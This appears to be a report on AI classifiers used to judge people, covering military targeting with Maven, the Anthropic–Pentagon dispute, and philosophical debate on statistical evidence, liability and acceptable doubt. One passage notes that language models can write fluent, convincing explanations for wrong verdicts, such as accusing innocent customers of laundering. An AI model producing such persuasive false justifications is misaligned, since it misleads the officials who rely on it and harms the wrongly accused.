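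A model can also read every page of every file, which no caseworker has time to do, and auditors can rerun it. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 real applicants with 495 of its models to find out what would have happened if each applicant had applied everywhere. No one could ask a human recruiter to make those 465,000 decisions again. Repeating a decision depends on the institution keeping the same model and prompt, since a change in either can change the verdict.

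Critics reply that accuracy per case is the wrong measure if a cheap, trusted classifier leads institutions to judge far more people. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can detect civilians whom people miss. But Kraus agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

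Language models can also write convincing reasons for a wrong verdict. A fluent explanation of why a customer's transfers fit a laundering pattern is harder to dismiss than TransUnion's alert on Ramirez, which was easy to disprove. The model can write such an explanation just as easily when the customer is innocent.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake, as the dispute over Maven's part in the Minab strike showed. The problem is partly institutional, since Robodebt's officials also escaped prosecution. But investigators could question those officials and read their emails, and a model's stated reasons are a poor substitute for that evidence.

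### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how much to delegate to AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and held that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove important for national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough.

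*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by May the government had barred Anthropic from military work, and that OpenAI and other companies had taken over its role. Kraus adds that Google was among the companies more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, eight years after employee protests led it to leave Project Maven.

Anthropic accepted that a machine could flag targets as long as a person made the decision, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over whether that person could be removed. Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, and Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance.

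The distinction matters less if the person has no time to think. The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told a newspaper that approving targets could become "a mere formality". Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the unit that used Maven to help Ukraine, expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

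## Whether a high probability of membership can justify harm

Most of the objections so far concern classifiers that make too many mistakes or give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a future classifier had neither fault and rated someone 95 percent likely to belong to a category. That is above the 91 percent threshold implied by Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio, so an official who weighed only the expected harms of acting and not acting should act. Many philosophers and lawyers think the official would still need more than a high probability to justify acting.

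### The prison yard

The best-known reason for doubt is an example from Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*. Of 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 join in killing a guard and one takes no part. The only witness is too far away to tell them apart. Prosecutors pick one prisoner at random and charge him with murder. He is 96 percent likely to be guilty, but most people would not convict him. Nesson held that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt rules out inferring one person's guilt from "aggregate likelihood".

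It is hard to say why a 96 percent probability of guilt seems too low to convict one of the 25 prisoners. When a researcher asked judges to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability, over two thirds chose 95 percent or less, so 96 percent would meet their standard. The same reasoning would convict all 25 prisoners, one of whom is certainly innocent, but that may not explain this. A court that tries 25 unrelated people on evidence that is right 96 percent of the time should also expect to convict one innocent person, and few people think it should acquit them all.

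Civil cases raise the same puzzle, which philosophers call the proof paradox. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts usually find against the company in the first case but not in the second.

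Courts are less consistent than the puzzle suggests. In 1980 a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts commonly accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over exposure to harmful substances. Krauss complains in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that philosophers have lost touch with what courts do. Still, the reluctance to punish on a statistic alone is widespread enough to need an explanation.

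Two invented suspects illustrate what each explanation implies for flags. A classifier rates both men 95 percent likely to belong to an armed group that fires rockets at a town. It flags Adam because his phone habits, friends and frequent moves resemble those of known members. It flags Ben because his face matches that of a man filmed loading a rocket launcher. The 95 percent already allows for other men who look like Ben.

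### Evidence with a causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagined two men who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. One pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. Tice is 95 percent likely to be the killer, but Thomson expected readers to feel uneasy about convicting him of murder on that basis, even though he is guilty of attempted murder.

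She suggested that people in such cases want evidence that is causally connected, in a suitable way, to the alleged fact. Suppose a swerving taxi forces a woman off the road, and Red Cab runs six in ten of the taxis in town. That proportion neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would count, because the taxi's being red would explain the report. Evidence that Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening would also count, because the party could explain the swerving.

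Thomson's concern was that a jury relying on statistics alone would be right only by luck. She did not claim that causal evidence is more reliable, and she accepted that witnesses can be wrong more often than statistics. Someone who holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery is 95 percent likely to lose, but a friend who says "I know you will lose" is claiming too much, even if he turns out to be right. A jury that convicts Tice by counting pellets does the same. Thomson was sympathetic to the view that the jury acts unjustly unless it has reason to think that some fact guarantees his guilt. The worse a mistaken conviction is compared with a mistaken acquittal, the surer the jury must be that it has that guarantee.

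Probability matters again at this last step, because a jury can only be more or less sure that a guarantee exists. But a high probability is not enough unless it is the probability of such a guarantee. Ben's flag meets the test because his loading the launcher would explain the film. Adam's flag might meet it in part. If commanders order members to change phones, membership would explain his habit, although the evidence is weak where many other people change phones too. Joining the group did not cause his age or his district, so those features do not meet the test. An official cannot tell from a single score that combines such features how much of the 95 percent comes from each.

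### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues ask what would have happened if the suspect had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if its holder would probably not have held it had it been false. In one standard example, 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten have bought tickets. A court that convicts John, one of the attendees, of gatecrashing on that statistic would have convicted him even if he had bought a ticket. It probably would not have convicted a ticket holder if it had relied on a video of someone climbing the fence.

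They then argue that courts should not care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other accepts statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. They write that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

Enoch and colleagues base their legal argument on incentives, adapting the law professor Chris Sanchirico's explanation of why courts distrust evidence of bad character. If John knows the court will convict everyone in the stadium, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. The 25th prisoner would likewise have less reason to stay out of the attack. Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to refuse a reliable statistic where incentives do not matter or other benefits outweigh them.

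Ross's 2020 survey of the debate, *Recent work on the proof paradox*, raises a difficulty for any rule that verdicts must be sensitive. A false verdict is never sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false. Under such a rule, a jury would be at fault for believing several convincing witnesses who all happened to be mistaken. The incentive argument avoids this problem because it applies to the general practice of relying on some kind of evidence, not to each verdict.

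On this account, Adam's flag is objectionable to the extent that he would have received it whether or not he joined the group. If it depends on his cousins and his district, he and his innocent neighbors gain little safety by refusing to join. Keeping the features secret would not remove the problem, because joining would still make little difference to his risk. If the flag depends on habits he would have only as a member, the objection mostly disappears. Ben's flag is sensitive, because the camera would probably not have matched him if he had stayed at home.

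### Who bears the mistakes

A wrongful conviction harms the prisoner equally whether it rests on a statistic or on a witness. The harm of error therefore cannot explain why the statistic in the prison yard case is not enough to convict without a further consideration, usually fairness. Ross describes an argument by the philosopher Marcello Di Bello that combines the aim of the best overall outcome with fairness constraints. It rules out convictions with a 1 in 100 chance of error in cases like the prison yard, but allows convictions based on DNA evidence.

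Fairness also matters between groups. Ross cites the argument that using statistics about race or sex can expose some people to an unfairly high risk of mistaken conviction. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 men like Adam. About 50 will be innocent, nearly all of them men who live among members and share their habits, and the same kind of people will be wrongly flagged next year. Among 1,000 flagged men like Ben, about 50 will also be innocent, but they will be men who happen to look like someone on film. That may be a wider group, unless face matching works worse for some populations than for others. The total harm is the same, so only someone who cares how it is distributed has a reason to treat the two flags differently.

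### DNA and the reply that all evidence is probabilistic

Skeptics reply that all evidence is probabilistic. The Blue Bus witness belongs to a class of witnesses who are wrong 30 percent of the time, just as the bus belongs to a class of buses of which 30 percent have other owners. Thomson granted that this might be so, but answered that a court can use statistics to decide how far to trust a witness's eyesight while still asking whether a red taxi caused what the witness saw.

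DNA is a harder case. Police may find a suspect only by running a crime-scene sample through a database, with no other evidence against him. An expert then puts the probability of error at, say, 1 in ten million. Ross reports that there is no legal consensus on whether that is enough to convict, but many people who would free the prisoner would convict this suspect.

The chance that an innocent person would match is easily mistaken for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In another of Thomson's examples, a witness describes a killer with four unusual features that only one man in ten million shares. Among a billion men, 100 would fit, so a defendant who fits is only 1 percent likely to be the killer. If an unrelated person's DNA has a 1 in ten million chance of matching, about seven innocent people in a country of 70 million should match. With no other evidence, the suspect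 would have roughly a 1 in 8 chance of being the source. A court needs a rarer profile, or another fact that reduces the number of possible sources.

On Thomson's account, a profile can be acceptable evidence if it is rare enough. She gave her imaginary killer a fifth feature, a single eye in the middle of his forehead, which only one living man was likely to have. The sighting then became causal evidence against that man, because nobody else could have produced it. On Enoch and colleagues' account, DNA evidence is acceptable because the police would probably not have found an innocent man's DNA at the scene. Di Bello's argument allows it because the chance of error is much smaller.

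The philosopher Martin Smith thinks a verdict is justified only if an error would need a special explanation, such as a lying witness. On his account, a DNA match alone is not enough, because a chance match needs no such explanation. Di Bello objects that the same reasoning might exclude fingerprints.

### What makes a person liable to be killed

Soldiers kill mainly to prevent harm, whereas courts punish people for what they have done. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) argues that a high probability of danger is not enough to justify killing someone, even to prevent harm. A person is liable to be killed, in McMahan's sense, if his own conduct means that killing him would not wrong him, even if he does not deserve to die. To be liable, he must be morally responsible, through an objectively unjustified action, for a threat of harm to someone who is not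 liable to it.

In McMahan's examples, liability depends heavily on the person's choices. A careful driver whose car goes out of control toward a pedestrian is liable, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. A man about to make a call on a phone that a villain has secretly rigged to set off a bomb is not liable, because he had no reason to expect that the call would endanger anyone. McMahan admits that the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight. Critics think such a slight difference cannot justify killing someone, and that McMahan's test might make many civilians liable in war.

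Another of McMahan's examples is close to Adam's situation. The twin brother of an escaped murderer knocks at a house to ask for help with his car. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The resident's mistake is reasonable, but the twin has done nothing to lose his right to life, and a stronger resemblance would not change that. McMahan thinks the twin may even kill the resident if that is his only way to survive.

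So if Adam is innocent, a 95 percent rating takes away none of his rights. Even if he is a member, he may not be liable. If only 60 percent of members have done anything to threaten people unjustly, a 95 percent chance of membership gives a 57 percent chance of liability. The law of war is more permissive about members of a state's armed forces, whom it treats as lawful targets because they are members. Ben's flag concerns an act that threatens others, which is the kind of fact that can make someone liable, although McMahan would also ask whether Ben had a just cause.

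### Whether a victim's rights depend on the evidence

McMahan's account explains who is liable, but a soldier who is unsure who is liable also needs to know what to do. In *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, van der Vossen (2016) argues that rights themselves depend partly on the evidence. In his main example, Annie can stop a bomber in three ways. One kills only the bomber, another also kills five innocent people, and a third also kills 95. She knows which option kills five but cannot tell the other two apart. She should choose the one that kills five, although she knows it is not the best, because guessing between the other two might kill 95.

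Bas van der Vossen concludes that what Annie ought to do depends on her evidence, and that other people's rights against her must depend on it too. If she had good reason to think the innocent twin was attacking her, he would be liable to defensive harm from her. The first conclusion is persuasive, but the second is hard to accept because it would mean that a more convincing false accusation leaves an innocent person with fewer rights. The philosopher Helen Frowe separates the two questions, so that Annie may be permitted to act even though the twin keeps his rights. Van der Vossen replies that a right against being attacked is meaningless if nobody has a duty to respect it.

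But he does not think a high probability is always enough. He compares one person who is 90 percent likely to be an attacker with a crowd of 100 people, 90 of whom are about to kill. Annie might be justified in killing the first person, but he thinks she clearly may not kill someone picked at random from the crowd. The expected benefit is the same in both cases, so the prison yard puzzle arises in self-defense as well as in court.

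### How much doubt a soldier may accept

The legal presumption of civilian status does not specify how much evidence overcomes it. One option is to borrow the criminal standard and let soldiers kill only when they are sure beyond a reasonable doubt. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, argues that this approach faces "insurmountable obstacles". Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes the objection that any fixed threshold is arbitrary, because nothing explains why it should be 95 percent rather than 94.

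A fixed threshold also gives odd results when actions are combined. Suppose a soldier may accept up to a 5 percent risk that a target is innocent. He may then carry out two separate strikes with a 4 percent risk each. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the two targets is innocent is 7.84 percent. The rule would therefore forbid the same two strikes if he planned them as a single operation.

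Seth Lazar prefers decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability, but he gives wrongful killing the special weight that rights require. The acceptable doubt then varies with what is at stake. If killing an innocent person counts as ten times as bad as failing to save one, a soldier who could save one person by killing a suspect again needs to be 91 percent sure that the suspect is not innocent. If the suspect might be about to kill 50 people, 17 percent is enough. Someone who thinks it plainly wrong to kill a person who is probably innocent will object to the method or want to give wrongful killing a much heavier weight.

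A soldier can also do a more serious wrong by taking a larger risk, even if the result is the same. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) describes a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version she had checked the building, and the chance that it was occupied was 1 percent. In the other she had heard a voice, and the chance was 80 percent. According to most theories, she is more to blame in the second version but the killing is equally bad. Lazar thinks the killing is worse too, and applies the same reasoning when the doubt is about whether the person killed is innocent.

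One of Lazar's reasons is respect. By going ahead at an 80 percent risk, Allie shows that she values avoiding the death of an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At a 1 percent risk, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. The other reason is security. People are secure only if others would spare them across a range of circumstances, and Allie's willingness to act at 80 percent leaves the man's survival much more to luck than a willingness to act only at 1 percent would.

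Under this principle, killing Adam and killing Ben would be equally serious wrongs if both were innocent, because the risk was 5 percent each time and the source of the doubt doesn't matter. A soldier would need one of the other accounts as well to justify treating the two men differently.

### Harm that can be repaid

Thomson's comparison of the two kinds of loss explains why civil courts can accept more doubt than criminal ones. A company wrongly ordered to pay loses roughly as much as an injured person wrongly denied compensation. Courts can also adjust damages to the probability that a defendant caused the harm. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to sue its manufacturers without showing which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer had to pay in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

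McMahan also argues that the pedestrian is permitted to kill the careful driver only because the harm cannot be divided between them. If each could suffer a minor injury instead of one of them dying, she might have to accept hers.

A benefits agency could apply the same idea to a doubtful flag by withholding a small part of a payment while it investigates, and returning it with interest if it clears the claimant. The proof paradox would then matter less, because the agency would not yet be treating the claimant as guilty. This works only if the agency looks for evidence about what the claimant did, and if she can manage without the money until then. A flag based on resemblance could justify that inquiry even on Thomson's view.

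An army that is 95 percent sure that Adam is a member has no comparable option once it decides to kill him. Before that, it can wait, watch him or try to capture him, any of which may produce evidence about what he has done. If it kills him and later learns he was innocent, it can compensate only his family.
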